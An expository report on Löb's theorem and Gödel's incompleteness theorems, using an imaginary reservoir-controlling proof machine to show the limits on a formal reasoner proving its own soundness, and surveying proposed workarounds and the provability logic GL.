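# Löb's theorem and self-referential reasoning machines: self-trust and the handling of unprecedented events

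## What a self-referential reasoning machine is

A self-referential reasoning machine is an idealised reasoner that reaches every conclusion by proof from fixed axioms, in a language rich enough to describe those proofs. The idea comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a theory about only whole numbers can express facts about its own proofs, and used this to establish two limits on what such a theory can prove. In 1955 Martin Löb added a more general limit, now called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a consistent reasoner of this type can prove "if I prove this, it is true" only for statements that it proves anyway.

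Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about formal systems. They apply to a reasoning machine if we treat what a theory proves as what the machine believes. A machine that plans ahead has to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about them.

### Theories and proofs

A theory T consists of a formal language, a set of axioms in that language and some rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a computer can check it line by line. "T proves φ" means that some proof in T ends with the sentence φ.

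The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. The number 2 is written SS0. Seven axioms fix how S, + and × behave; for instance, x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) points out that these seven alone cannot even prove that x + y always equals y + x. Peano arithmetic therefore adds induction: if 0 has a property, and Sx has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property the language can express, so there are infinitely many axioms, but a computer can still check whether any given sentence is one of them.

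Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y)
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the axiom x + 0 = x
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 1 and 2, by putting equals for equals

(A fully formal version would list the two axioms as lines of their own.)

T is *consistent* if there is no sentence such that T proves both it and its negation. T is *sound* if everything it proves is true when its symbols have their intended meaning. Soundness is the stronger property. The logician Bruno Marchal illustrates the difference in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004). A machine that asserts that London is the capital of France may only be mistaken about geography, but if it also asserts that London is not the capital of France, it is inconsistent. This is more serious because, in classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language.

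A sentence is *undecided* in T if it belongs to T's language and T proves neither the sentence nor its negation. A claim that T's language cannot express is therefore neither decided nor undecided in T.

### Writing proofs as numbers

Peano arithmetic is about numbers, and proofs are strings of symbols. Gödel's way across was to give every string a number. Oberhoff compares this to ASCII, the code by which computers store text, and recommends a simple version: treat the symbols of the language as digits and read each string as one long number. Take 1 for the symbol 0, 2 for S, 3 for =, 4 for +, 5 and 6 for the two brackets, and 9 for the start of a new line. (A full code needs more than ten digits, for the variables and logical signs, but works the same way.)

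The sentence S0 + S0 = SS0 then has the code number 214213221. The whole three-line proof has the code number

2142132521416921413219214213221.

Facts about the proof can now be stated as facts about this number. The proof's last line is S0 + S0 = SS0, for example, which means that the number leaves a remainder of 9214213221 when divided by 10,000,000,000. "Every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines" takes far more work to translate, but it is also a fact about the number. A program can test it by going through the lines in order, rejecting the list at the first line that fails, and then comparing the last line with the sentence to be proved. Oberhoff's version of this program takes a few lines, while Gödel, who had no programming languages, needed a chain of 46 definitions.

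The seven basic axioms are enough to prove the result of any such computation. So there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code number of a proof in T of the sentence with code number y, and for any two specific numbers, T proves either the formula or its negation, whichever is true.

"φ is provable in T" then becomes "there is a number x that codes a proof of φ". Logicians abbreviate this arithmetical sentence as □φ, pronounced "box φ". The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that the notation is slightly misleading, because □φ contains only the code number of φ, not φ itself.

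If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because the proof can be checked within T. If T does not prove φ, there is no guarantee that T proves ¬□φ ("φ is not provable"). A search would have to confirm that no number codes a proof of φ, and there are infinitely many numbers to check. T can rule out each number separately without proving the general statement ¬□φ.

### Self-reference and Gödel's two theorems

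A theory that can describe its own sentences can also contain sentences about themselves. This is the content of the *diagonal lemma*. For any property A that the language can express, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(the code number of D).

The construction replaces a formula's variable with the formula's own code number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets it out in full. It starts with the formula B(x), which means "when the number x replaces the variable in the formula with code number x, the resulting sentence has property A". B(x) has its own code number, k. Putting k in place of x gives B(k), which is about the sentence obtained by putting k into the formula with code number k. That formula is B(x), so the sentence obtained is B(k) itself.

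Marchal applies this to the property of being odd, which yields a sentence that is true if and only if its own code number is odd. Under a decimal code like the one above, we could tell whether that sentence is true from its last symbol. This type of self-reference is not paradoxical. It is also weaker than the phrase "a sentence about itself" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma shows only that two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they mean the same thing.

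Gödel applied the construction to the property of not being provable in T, which gives a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G, by checking the proof, and also ¬□G, from the equivalence. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. To show that T does not prove G's negation either, Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936 by using a different sentence. The result is the *first incompleteness theorem*: if T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, some sentence of its language is undecided in T. The arithmetic has to include both addition and multiplication; the theory of addition alone leaves no sentence undecided.

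Let ⊥ stand for an absurdity such as 0 = 1, so that ¬□⊥ is the arithmetical sentence for "T is consistent". By the *second incompleteness theorem*, T does not prove ¬□⊥ if T is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires (Peano arithmetic is more than enough).

The theorem only concerns what T itself can prove, and other theories may prove T consistent. One of them is T with ¬□⊥ added as an axiom, but the theorem also applies to this enlarged theory, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Even if T could prove its own consistency, the proof would give someone who doubted T no reason to stop, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

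The second theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound, even about its own consistency. An example is Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If this enlarged theory led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, but it proves the false statement that it is inconsistent.

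### From a theory to a machine

Imagine a computer that generates every finite list of sentences in order of length, checks each list, and asserts the last line of every list that is a correct proof in T. It eventually asserts every theorem of T and never asserts anything else. In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Re: Lobian Machine*, Marchal identifies a theory with a theorem prover of this type. He calls the machine "Löbian" if its theory is rich enough to prove Gödel's second theorem about itself. He also counts a machine as believing a sentence if and only if it asserts it. A self-referential reasoner is therefore a machine that believes exactly what T proves and can state facts about its own proofs, and □φ can also be read as "the machine believes φ".

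"Believes" has a technical meaning here. The logician Raymond Smullyan, who popularised this usage in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, has his reasoners believe every logical truth and every consequence of what they believe. He concedes that this "implies something like immortality", so he reads "believes" as "believes or will believe". This idealisation is reasonable for studying what a machine cannot prove, because a real controller with the same theory and a deadline would prove fewer sentences. Anything the machine cannot prove with unlimited time is also beyond the real controller, however fast its processor.

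In other ways the machine is unlike a human believer. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, one of Marchal's correspondents remarked that if he does not believe in Santa Claus, he also believes that he does not believe in him. This need not hold for the machine because, as explained above, having no proof of φ is different from having a proof that there is none. The correspondent suggested reading the box as "is sure of". Marchal replied in *Re: Lob + New Views On Mind-Body Connection* that Gödel's second theorem rules this out. He said that being sure of p should mean believing p where p is also true, whereas the box alone does not guarantee that p is true.

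When the machine proves something about "my proofs", it is reasoning about a description of T written in numbers, which involves no inner awareness. Marchal compares this to someone discussing their own body with a surgeon.

### The reservoir machine

The running example in this report is the *reservoir machine*, an imaginary self-referential reasoner that controls a reservoir and keeps records of it. Its theory T contains Peano arithmetic, vocabulary and axioms for seasons, water levels and pumps, and an axiom for each entry in the records. Gödel's incompleteness theorems still apply despite the extra vocabulary, since both hold for any consistent theory of this type that includes enough arithmetic.

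The records cover 98 seasons, during which the water never passed mark 9 on the gauge. They also list 20 pump stoppages of four kinds, which occurred 10, 6, 3 and 1 times. The machine's language has no term for living organisms because its designers saw no need for one.

An event is *unprecedented* if the machine has not observed any event of its kind. There are two types of unprecedented event. An *unseen* event is one that the machine's language can describe but that has never been observed. For example, "The water passes mark 9 in season 99" is a sentence of the language. If the axioms about water do not settle it, it is undecided in T, but in a much more ordinary way than Gödel's G, because someone can find out whether it is true by reading the gauge in season 99.

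An *unrepresented* event is one that no sentence of the machine's present language describes. Suppose mussels begin to clog the intake pipe. The machine can record that the flow is falling. It can also record a pump stoppage that belongs to none of its four kinds, which would be an unseen event. But it has no sentence, true, false or undecided, saying that mussels are growing in the pipe. The machine can assign a degree of belief to an undecided sentence or wait for evidence about it, but it can do neither when it has no sentence for the event.

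The first of the designer's two tasks is to decide how far such a machine may rely on its own future conclusions. Suppose that next season it will lower the water whenever it proves that lowering is safe. To approve this plan today by proof, the machine would naturally rely on the general principle that whatever it proves safe is safe. That principle is a statement about the machine's own soundness, the type of statement that Löb's theorem restricts.

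The other task is to decide what the machine should do when the water passes mark 9, or when something happens in the pipe that it has no words for. The records contain no earlier case of either. Nobody can work out a response to every such event in advance, so the machine will have to act on conclusions it draws only once the event happens. Deciding how far it can trust those conclusions is the first task again.

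## Proving Löb's theorem and checking whether a machine falls under it

Löb's theorem determines which soundness statements, sentences of the form □φ → φ, a machine can prove. Löb arrived at it by answering Henkin's question about whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable.

### Henkin's question

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin published a short problem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gödel had built a sentence G that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin considered the opposite case, a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H, and asked whether T proves H or leaves it undecided.

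The reasoning that settled Gödel's case does not show whether T proves H. Suppose T is sound. Then □H and H are both true if T proves H and both false if it does not, and either case is coherent. Henkin did not ask whether T might refute H, and Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, suggest why. If T proved ¬H, it would prove that H is unprovable. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

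Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He accepted any formula P(x) for which T proves P(n) exactly when n is the code number of a theorem. Halbach and Visser explain how this leads to opposite answers, using simpler examples that Henkin himself suggested:

- Take the formula "x is q, or sentence x is provable". With the diagonal construction, choose q to name the code number of the sentence "q is q, or sentence q is provable". T proves this sentence immediately, because q is q.
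- Take the formula "x is not r, and sentence x is provable". Choose r to name the code number of "r is not r, and sentence r is provable". T refutes this sentence just as quickly.

If T is sound, it proves each formula for exactly the code numbers of its theorems, so both formulas meet Kreisel's criterion. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "provable", even if the two hold of the same sentences. He wanted the answer for the ordinary formula, "there is a number that codes a proof of x".

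Kreisel's examples also depend on how the self-reference is constructed, which he did not mention. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, applies Gödel's usual diagonal construction to the formula with r and obtains a sentence that T proves. The same formula therefore yields both a provable and a refutable "Henkin sentence". Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, add that the result can also depend on the choice of code numbers.

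These choices make no difference for the ordinary formula. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T proves every sentence H for which it proves H ↔ □H. His first version answered only Henkin's question, but the journal's referee noticed that the argument shows more generally that, for any sentence φ, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. When Visser later asked Henkin whether he had been the referee, Henkin confirmed it. Henkin's sentence is a special case because H ↔ □H includes □H → H.

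Löb's answer is about provability, and *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) warns against inferring truth from provability. The consistent but unsound theory discussed earlier, Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, proves both that axiom and the statement that the axiom is provable. It therefore proves the two equivalent, so the axiom meets the condition on H even though it is false.

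### The proof

The proof needs four facts about T, which are the Löb conditions:

- **Self-reference.** For every φ there is a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
- **Necessitation.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **Distribution.** T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- **Introspection.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

Peano arithmetic meets all four conditions. The diagonal lemma supplies ψ, because the language can express the property "if sentence x is provable, then φ". Necessitation holds because T can check any particular proof. Distribution holds because a proof of φ → χ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line χ, is a proof of χ.

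Introspection is easy to confuse with necessitation. Necessitation is a fact about T that we can observe from outside, while introspection requires T to prove this general fact about itself, which takes induction. Neither condition yields φ → □φ, which would mean that every truth is provable.

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by self-reference
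2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from one half of line 1
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by distribution from line 2
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution again
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by introspection
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition □φ → φ
8. ψ, from line 7 and the other half of line 1
9. □ψ, by necessitation from line 8
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9

The first six lines hold for any φ. The proof uses the supposition only at line 7, to replace "φ is provable" with φ.

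Let φ be "lowering the water next season is safe". If the reservoir machine can prove "if I prove that lowering is safe, then it is safe", the ten lines give it a proof that lowering is safe, without using any facts about water or pumps. So a consistent machine can prove this soundness statement only if its axioms already establish that lowering is safe. It also cannot prove the soundness statement for "the water passes mark 9 in season 99" if its axioms leave that sentence undecided. The soundness statement for 1 + 1 = 2 is easy to prove, because the machine can prove 1 + 1 = 2 and any statement implies a sentence already proved.

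A designer might add the missing statement as an axiom. The result depends on which theory □ refers to. If □ still means provability in the old theory T, the axiom is true whenever T is sound, and adding it is harmless. But the machine now uses a larger theory, and the axiom covers only the smaller one. The designer could instead use the diagonal lemma to write an axiom in which □ means provability in the theory that includes the axiom itself. Löb's theorem then applies to this enlarged theory, and the machine proves that lowering is safe whether or not it is.

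### Gödel's second theorem and Curry's paradox

*Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) notes that Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we take φ to be the absurdity ⊥. The soundness statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "T is consistent". By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, T proves ⊥. The sentence ψ in the proof then satisfies ψ ↔ (□ψ → ⊥), which amounts to ψ ↔ ¬□ψ, the equivalence for Gödel's sentence G.

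The derivation also works in the other direction. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and let U be T with ¬φ as an additional axiom. Then U proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. U can also prove that T fails to prove φ exactly when U is consistent. So U proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. This means ¬φ contradicts T, so T proves φ.

Löb's original paper ends with a paradox that uses almost the same reasoning. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ...". Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, so A is true if B is. Since we supposed that B is true, A is true. This shows that if B is true, A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whichever sentence we chose for A. Logicians call this Curry's paradox, after Haskell Curry, who published a version in 1942. Unlike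 the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), it does not use negation.

The philosopher Graham Priest compares the two arguments in the journal *Inference* (2021). Each starts from a sentence of the form "if this sentence has property Q, then A", where Q is truth in one case and provability in the other. Each then derives "if the sentence has Q, then if it has Q, A" and merges the two identical conditions into one, a step logicians call *contraction*. In Löb's proof, this step takes us from lines 4 and 5 to line 6.

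Curry's paradox applies to B, without restriction, the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it states. Löb's proof has no such principle for provability, so it uses the three conditions on □ and supposes □φ → φ for a single sentence φ. The usual diagnosis, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, is that no consistent theory of this type can apply the principle about truth to every sentence of its own language. Curry's argument therefore fails, but Löb's is valid because it doesn't use that principle.

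Priest thinks this comparison overlooks a difference. On the usual diagnosis, some instances of the principle about truth are false, whereas every instance of □φ → φ is true if T is sound, even though T cannot prove all of them. He thinks a good theory of arithmetic should prove them all, and he is willing to change the rules of logic to achieve this.

### A test for a proposed reasoner

The ten lines use the box only through the Löb conditions. We can therefore replace "proves" with any other notion of belief or knowledge and ask four questions about the reasoner:

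1. Can its language form sentences that refer to themselves and to its beliefs?
2. Does it accept that it believes the consequences of its beliefs?
3. When it proves something, does it also prove that it believes it?
4. Does it accept that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it?

If the answer to all four is yes, the reasoner can believe "if I believe φ, then φ" only when it already believes φ. Smullyan calls such reasoners "modest". A consistent reasoner of this kind also cannot believe that it is consistent.

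In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Ahrenbach applied these conditions to the usual logics of knowledge and belief. Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". All three logics below include distribution and necessitation.

| Logic | Subject | Principle about the agent's own reliability | Principles about noticing its own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | knowledge | Kφ → φ | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ |
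| S4 | knowledge | Kφ → φ | Kφ → KKφ |
| KD45 | belief | ¬B⊥ | Bφ → BBφ and ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ |

Introspection holds in S5 even though it is not a listed axiom, because Kφ → KKφ follows from the two principles in the table by a standard derivation, which Ahrenbach gives. The answer to questions 2, 3 and 4 is therefore yes for all three logics. If we also allow self-reference, Löb's theorem follows. In S5 and S4 the agent accepts Kφ → φ for every φ, so it can prove every sentence. In KD45 it accepts ¬B⊥, which is the same as B⊥ → ⊥, so it can prove ⊥.

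The logics are consistent as they stand, though. If we delete every K and B from their axioms, Kφ → KKφ becomes φ → φ, ¬B⊥ becomes ¬⊥, and every other axiom also becomes a logical truth. The rules lead from logical truths only to logical truths, so no proof in these logics can end in a contradiction. The problem comes from the sentence ψ ↔ (Kψ → φ), which is not available in any of them, because K attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, and the language has no code numbers with which a sentence could refer to itself.

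Ahrenbach accepts that leaving out such sentences avoids the contradiction, but thinks it limits the logic too much. People understand "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so a logic for human-like agents should be able to express it. This demand is reasonable, but his other argument is weaker. It is that theorists already add a self-referential notion to these logics, common knowledge, where φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. This type of self-reference is much safer, as we can see by deleting the operators. If C stands for "φ is common knowledge", the definition reduces to C ↔ (φ and C), which holds if C is false, whereas Gödel's equivalence ψ ↔ ¬Kψ reduces to ψ ↔ ¬ψ, which cannot hold.

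If the reservoir machine treats knowledge as a property of code numbers, its designer cannot exclude self-reference. T contains Peano arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies to every property of code numbers that T's language can express.

### Montague's result and Ahrenbach's own logics

As a remedy, Ahrenbach gives up introspection and proposes two logics that combine knowledge and belief. In both, knowledge is true, the agent believes what it knows, and it never believes a contradiction. The agent believes φ only if it does not believe (in one logic) or does not know (in the other) that it fails to know φ. He uses small diagrams to show that neither introspection for belief nor Löb's theorem follows from his axioms, so he calls the logics "Löb-safe".

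An older result shows that this does not make them safe for agents with self-reference. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that a theory with a modest amount of arithmetic is inconsistent if it has a property K of sentences that satisfies necessitation and Kφ → φ for every φ. The argument takes five lines:

1. λ ↔ ¬Kλ, by self-reference
2. Kλ → λ, because whatever the agent knows is true
3. ¬Kλ, since by lines 1 and 2 Kλ would imply its own negation
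4. λ, from lines 1 and 3
5. Kλ, by necessitation from line 4

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and the argument uses neither distribution nor introspection. Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep necessitation and Kφ → φ, so the same five lines derive a contradiction in them once λ is available. His diagrams contain no sentence like λ, so they do not count against this. His logics are consistent without self-reference, but S5 is also consistent without it.

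David Kaplan and Montague had found a related contradiction in 1960 while analysing the surprise examination puzzle. They used a sentence equivalent to "the agent knows that this sentence is false". They assumed that what the agent knows is true, that the agent knows this, and that it knows simple consequences of what it knows. They did not need introspection either.

So the four questions are not a complete test. If the answer to question 4 is no, Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the reasoner, but the reasoner may still be inconsistent. The designer also has to ask whether it accepts "if I believe φ, then φ" for every φ. If it does, and the answers to questions 1 and 3 are yes, it is inconsistent.

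Ahrenbach's diagnosis is more accurate for belief. Suppose we remove knowledge from his logics and keep only distribution, necessitation and ¬B⊥ for belief. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's work on theories of truth (1987) shows that a property with these features can coexist with self-reference. Such an agent can believe that it is consistent, but it must do without both of KD45's introspection principles. With Bφ → BBφ, Löb's theorem applies again, and ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ leads more directly to a contradiction. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to ¬Bλ. If the agent did not believe λ, it would believe that it did not, and so would believe λ. Hence it believes λ, which makes λ false. The agent can prove that λ is false, so by necessitation it also believes ¬λ, and its beliefs contradict each other.

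A designer also cannot remove introspection from the reservoir machine just by dropping an axiom. That works in a logic where B is a basic symbol, because there we choose the axioms. But the machine's box abbreviates a particular sentence about numbers, and introspection is a theorem about those numbers. To remove it, the designer has to change either what the box means or what the machine can prove about numbers.

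### Changing what counts as a proof

In Rosser's version of provability, φ is *Rosser-provable* if some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. But T can prove that ⊥ is not Rosser-provable. Some number n codes a proof of ¬⊥, and T proves that no number below n codes a proof of ⊥. Any proof of ⊥ would therefore have a code larger than n, so ⊥ does not meet the definition.

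Solomon Feferman's 1960 version restricts the axioms. φ is provable in his sense if, for some n, the first n axioms are consistent and φ follows from them. Peano arithmetic can prove, for each particular n, that its first n axioms are consistent, so again no theorem is lost. It can also prove that ⊥ is not provable in this sense.

Both versions satisfy necessitation if T is consistent, so each must fail another condition, or the ten lines would produce a contradiction. Feferman's version satisfies distribution but not introspection, and Rosser's fails at least one of the two. Halbach and Visser list both among the formulas that meet Kreisel's criterion but intuitively do not express provability. They also report Visser's finding that Feferman's version has infinitely many Henkin sentences that T cannot prove equivalent to one another, so Henkin's question has no single answer for that version.

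If the designer changes only the formula, the machine still acts on ordinary proofs, so its new theorem doesn't describe what it acts on. The designer could instead rebuild the machine to look for an earlier refutation before it acts on a proof. The machine could then prove that it will never act on ⊥. It still could not prove that everything it acts on is true, because Montague's result covers any version of provability that satisfies necessitation. If T proves or refutes φ, T can prove the soundness statement for φ under Rosser's version. The soundness statements it cannot prove therefore all concern undecided sentences, such as those about next season's water, where the gaps would do the most harm.

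### Weakening the arithmetic

Slightly weakening a system's arithmetic does not free it from Löb's theorem. Robinson arithmetic (Q) has addition and multiplication but no induction. Kreisel, reversing his 1953 view, held that a formula counts as expressing provability in a theory only if the theory proves conditions like Löb's. Q is too weak to prove them, so he thought it pointless to ask whether Q proves its own consistency.

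Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, rejects this argument. The consistency sentence can keep its ordinary arithmetical meaning while we ask whether Q proves it. Mathematicians likewise ask whether a theorem can be proved without the axiom of choice, without taking its meaning to have changed.

Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved in 1976 that, under one standard way of coding lists, Q does not prove its own consistency. They considered a theory stronger than Q, but still without induction, and a toy system whose only sentences are ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥ and whose only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥. The toy system obviously never proves ⊥. But without induction, the stronger theory cannot rule out an infinitely long "proof" in which every ⊥ follows from an earlier ⊥ and there is no first one. Pavel Pudlák later extended Gödel's own argument to Q, and Visser notes that this extension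 also shows that Löb's theorem applies to Q.

Dan Willard weakened arithmetic in a different way, developing systems from the 1990s whose basic operations are subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than the one they start from. These systems can describe addition and multiplication, but cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Distribution relies on joining two proofs into one, and the code number of the joined proof is roughly as large as the product of the old ones, so the system cannot prove in general that the joined proof exists.

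Willard could then add an axiom stating that the whole system, including that axiom, is consistent, and prove from outside the system that no contradiction results. The system proves its own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom. In the versions that can still prove that any two numbers have a sum, the axiom states only that a restricted method of proof yields no contradiction.

A reservoir machine of this type could multiply a particular area by a particular depth, but it could not prove that every area and depth give a volume. It also needs more than consistency, because a consistent machine can still be wrong about whether lowering the water is safe, just as the unsound but consistent theory above is wrong about Peano arithmetic.

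### Changing the logic, or the form of the claim

Priest's solution is to allow contradictions. In a *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction does not imply every other sentence. Some theories of arithmetic with such a logic prove every truth about the whole numbers, and also prove □φ → φ for every φ. They prove both Gödel's sentence G and its negation. The proof of Löb's theorem fails because these logics do not, in general, allow the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". According to the essay in *Inference*, nobody knows whether these theories prove Henkin's sentence. The lack of that inference step would be a serious problem for a machine that acts on proof. It would have the statement "if I prove that lowering is safe, then it is safe", but a proof that lowering is safe would not entitle it to draw the conclusion.

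Sergei Artemov argued in 2019 that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, if we state consistency properly. On his view, consistency is a scheme that contains, for each list of sentences, the claim that the list is not a proof of ⊥. Gödel's ¬□⊥ combines these claims into a single, stronger sentence about every number. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any list and constructs a proof in Peano arithmetic that the list is not a proof of ⊥. He also shows that Peano arithmetic can verify that the procedure always works. He takes this as a partial vindication of David Hilbert's programme, which sought to prove the consistency of mathematics by elementary means.

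Gödel's theorem is about the single sentence, so Artemov's result does not contradict it. The dispute is over whether the scheme should be called "consistency". One reason for doubt is that a much simpler procedure also works. It checks whether a given list is a proof of ⊥. If the list is not, the check supplies the required proof. If it is, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim that the list is not a proof of ⊥. Peano arithmetic can verify this procedure, and so can the unsound theory with the false axiom. That theory thereby proves every claim in the scheme for itself while also proving that it is inconsistent. A defender of Artemov can answer that his procedure does not rely on this trick, since it uses definitions of truth for sentences of limited complexity to show that the lines of a given proof are true.

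Whichever side is right, the scheme is not enough for the reservoir machine. The machine can show that each finished proof does not end in ⊥, but to approve next season's plan today, it needs a general statement that also covers proofs it has not yet found.

### Giving up knowledge of one's own truthfulness

The remaining option is to accept the limit. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2018) constructs a machine that knows only true things and knows exactly which program it is, but does not know that everything it knows is true. Its language is the language of arithmetic with an added operator K.

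Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a machine can make the opposite choice. His machine knows that whatever it knows is true, and that it is *some* program, but not which one. William Reinhardt had shown that no machine of this type can know both its own truthfulness and its own program. This connects with Montague's result because a machine that knows its program can translate K into arithmetic, replacing "I know φ" with "program number m lists φ", to which the diagonal lemma applies. Carlson's machine cannot make this translation, so it never obtains the sentence λ.

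Alexander's construction has to avoid circularity, because the machine's axioms mention the program that lists their consequences. For each number n, he writes down a theory consisting of arithmetic, the laws of knowledge without truthfulness, and axioms equating what the machine knows with what program n lists. Kleene's recursion theorem, a counterpart of the diagonal lemma for programs, guarantees that for some n, program n lists exactly the consequences of the theory that mentions it. For that n the axioms are true, so Kφ → φ holds for every φ, but the machine knows this only for some φ.

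Alexander also reports results about groups of machines that know one another's programs. Each machine can know that the machines below it in some ordering are truthful, as long as the ordering contains no infinite descent. If it does, no such group exists in which the machines also know some basic facts about computable orderings.

The reservoir machine is in the same position as Alexander's machine. Its box is defined from its own axioms and rules, so it knows its own code. A designer who wants it to keep ordinary logic, full arithmetic and an accurate description of its own proofs has to give up on it having a general proof that it is sound.

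## Working out what the machine can prove about itself

A machine that cannot prove its own soundness can still prove many general laws about its proofs. A small logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb, lets us calculate which ones. GL replaces a sentence such as "lowering the water is safe" with a letter p, and represents only how □ combines with words like "not" and "if". This makes GL so much simpler than T that a computer can decide whether it proves any given formula, which is impossible in general for T.

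### Deriving laws in GL

The axioms of GL are:

- every logical truth, such as □p ∨ ¬□p
- □(p → q) → (□p → □q), which is distribution
- □(□p → p) → □p, which is Löb's axiom

The two rules are that we may infer B from A and A → B, and that we may infer □A from A (necessitation). Any formula may replace a letter.

The machine can prove Löb's theorem about itself, namely that if it proves the soundness statement for p, it proves p. This statement is called Löb's axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it first appeared in this form in 1963, in a paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not discuss arithmetic.

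Introspection, □p → □□p, is missing from the list because it follows from the other axioms. Write A for "p and □p". Then GL proves:

1. p → (□A → A), because □A gives □p, and p and □p together are A
2. □p → □(□A → A), by necessitation and distribution from line 1
3. □(□A → A) → □A, by Löb's axiom
4. □A → □□p, because A includes □p
5. □p → □□p, from lines 2, 3 and 4

A second derivation gives a law that is less familiar:

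1. □⊥ → □p, because an absurdity implies everything
2. □¬□p → □¬□⊥, by reversing line 1 and then using necessitation and distribution
3. □¬□⊥ → □⊥, by Löb's axiom, because ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥
4. □¬□p → □⊥, from lines 2 and 3

So if the machine proves that it will never prove a particular sentence, whatever that sentence is, the machine is inconsistent. Suppose the reservoir machine searches for a proof that lowering the water is safe, and no such proof exists. If the machine is consistent, it can never prove that the search will fail. Its designer therefore has to give it some other rule for stopping, such as a deadline.

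### Testing a formula with worlds

We can show that GL does not prove a formula by finding a counterexample among the models that Saul Kripke developed in the late 1950s for logics of necessity. A model for GL is a finite set of *worlds*, some of which "see" others. No world sees itself, and if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u, so there are no loops. Each letter is true or false at each world, and "not" and "if" work as usual within a world. □φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world it sees.

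A world that sees no others is a dead end. Every sentence of the form □φ is true there, because a dead end sees no world where φ could fail. *Forever Undecided* makes the same point with an imaginary family whose members each think p is necessary exactly when all their ancestors believe p. The first generation has no ancestors, so its members think everything is necessary, even absurdities.

The soundness schema, □p → p, is not a law of GL. The smallest counterexample has one world, where p is false. No world is accessible from it, so □p is true there and □p → p is false. If we take ⊥ for p, □p means "I am inconsistent", and it is still true at this world. GL therefore cannot prove "I am consistent", which is the modal counterpart of Gödel's second theorem.

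Löb's axiom, by contrast, holds at every world. Suppose □p is false at w. Then w sees a world where p is false. From there, keep moving to a world the current one sees where p is false, for as long as possible. The model is finite and has no loops, so this ends at a world v where p is false but p is true at every world v sees. At v, □p is true and p is false, so □p → p fails. Since w sees v, □(□p → p) is false at w. So whenever □(□p → p) is true at a world, □p is true there too.

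Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas true at every world of every such model. He did not know at the time that GL had anything to do with arithmetic. His result means that every formula has either a proof in GL or a finite counterexample, and the length of the formula limits how large a counterexample we need to look for.

### Solovay's two theorems

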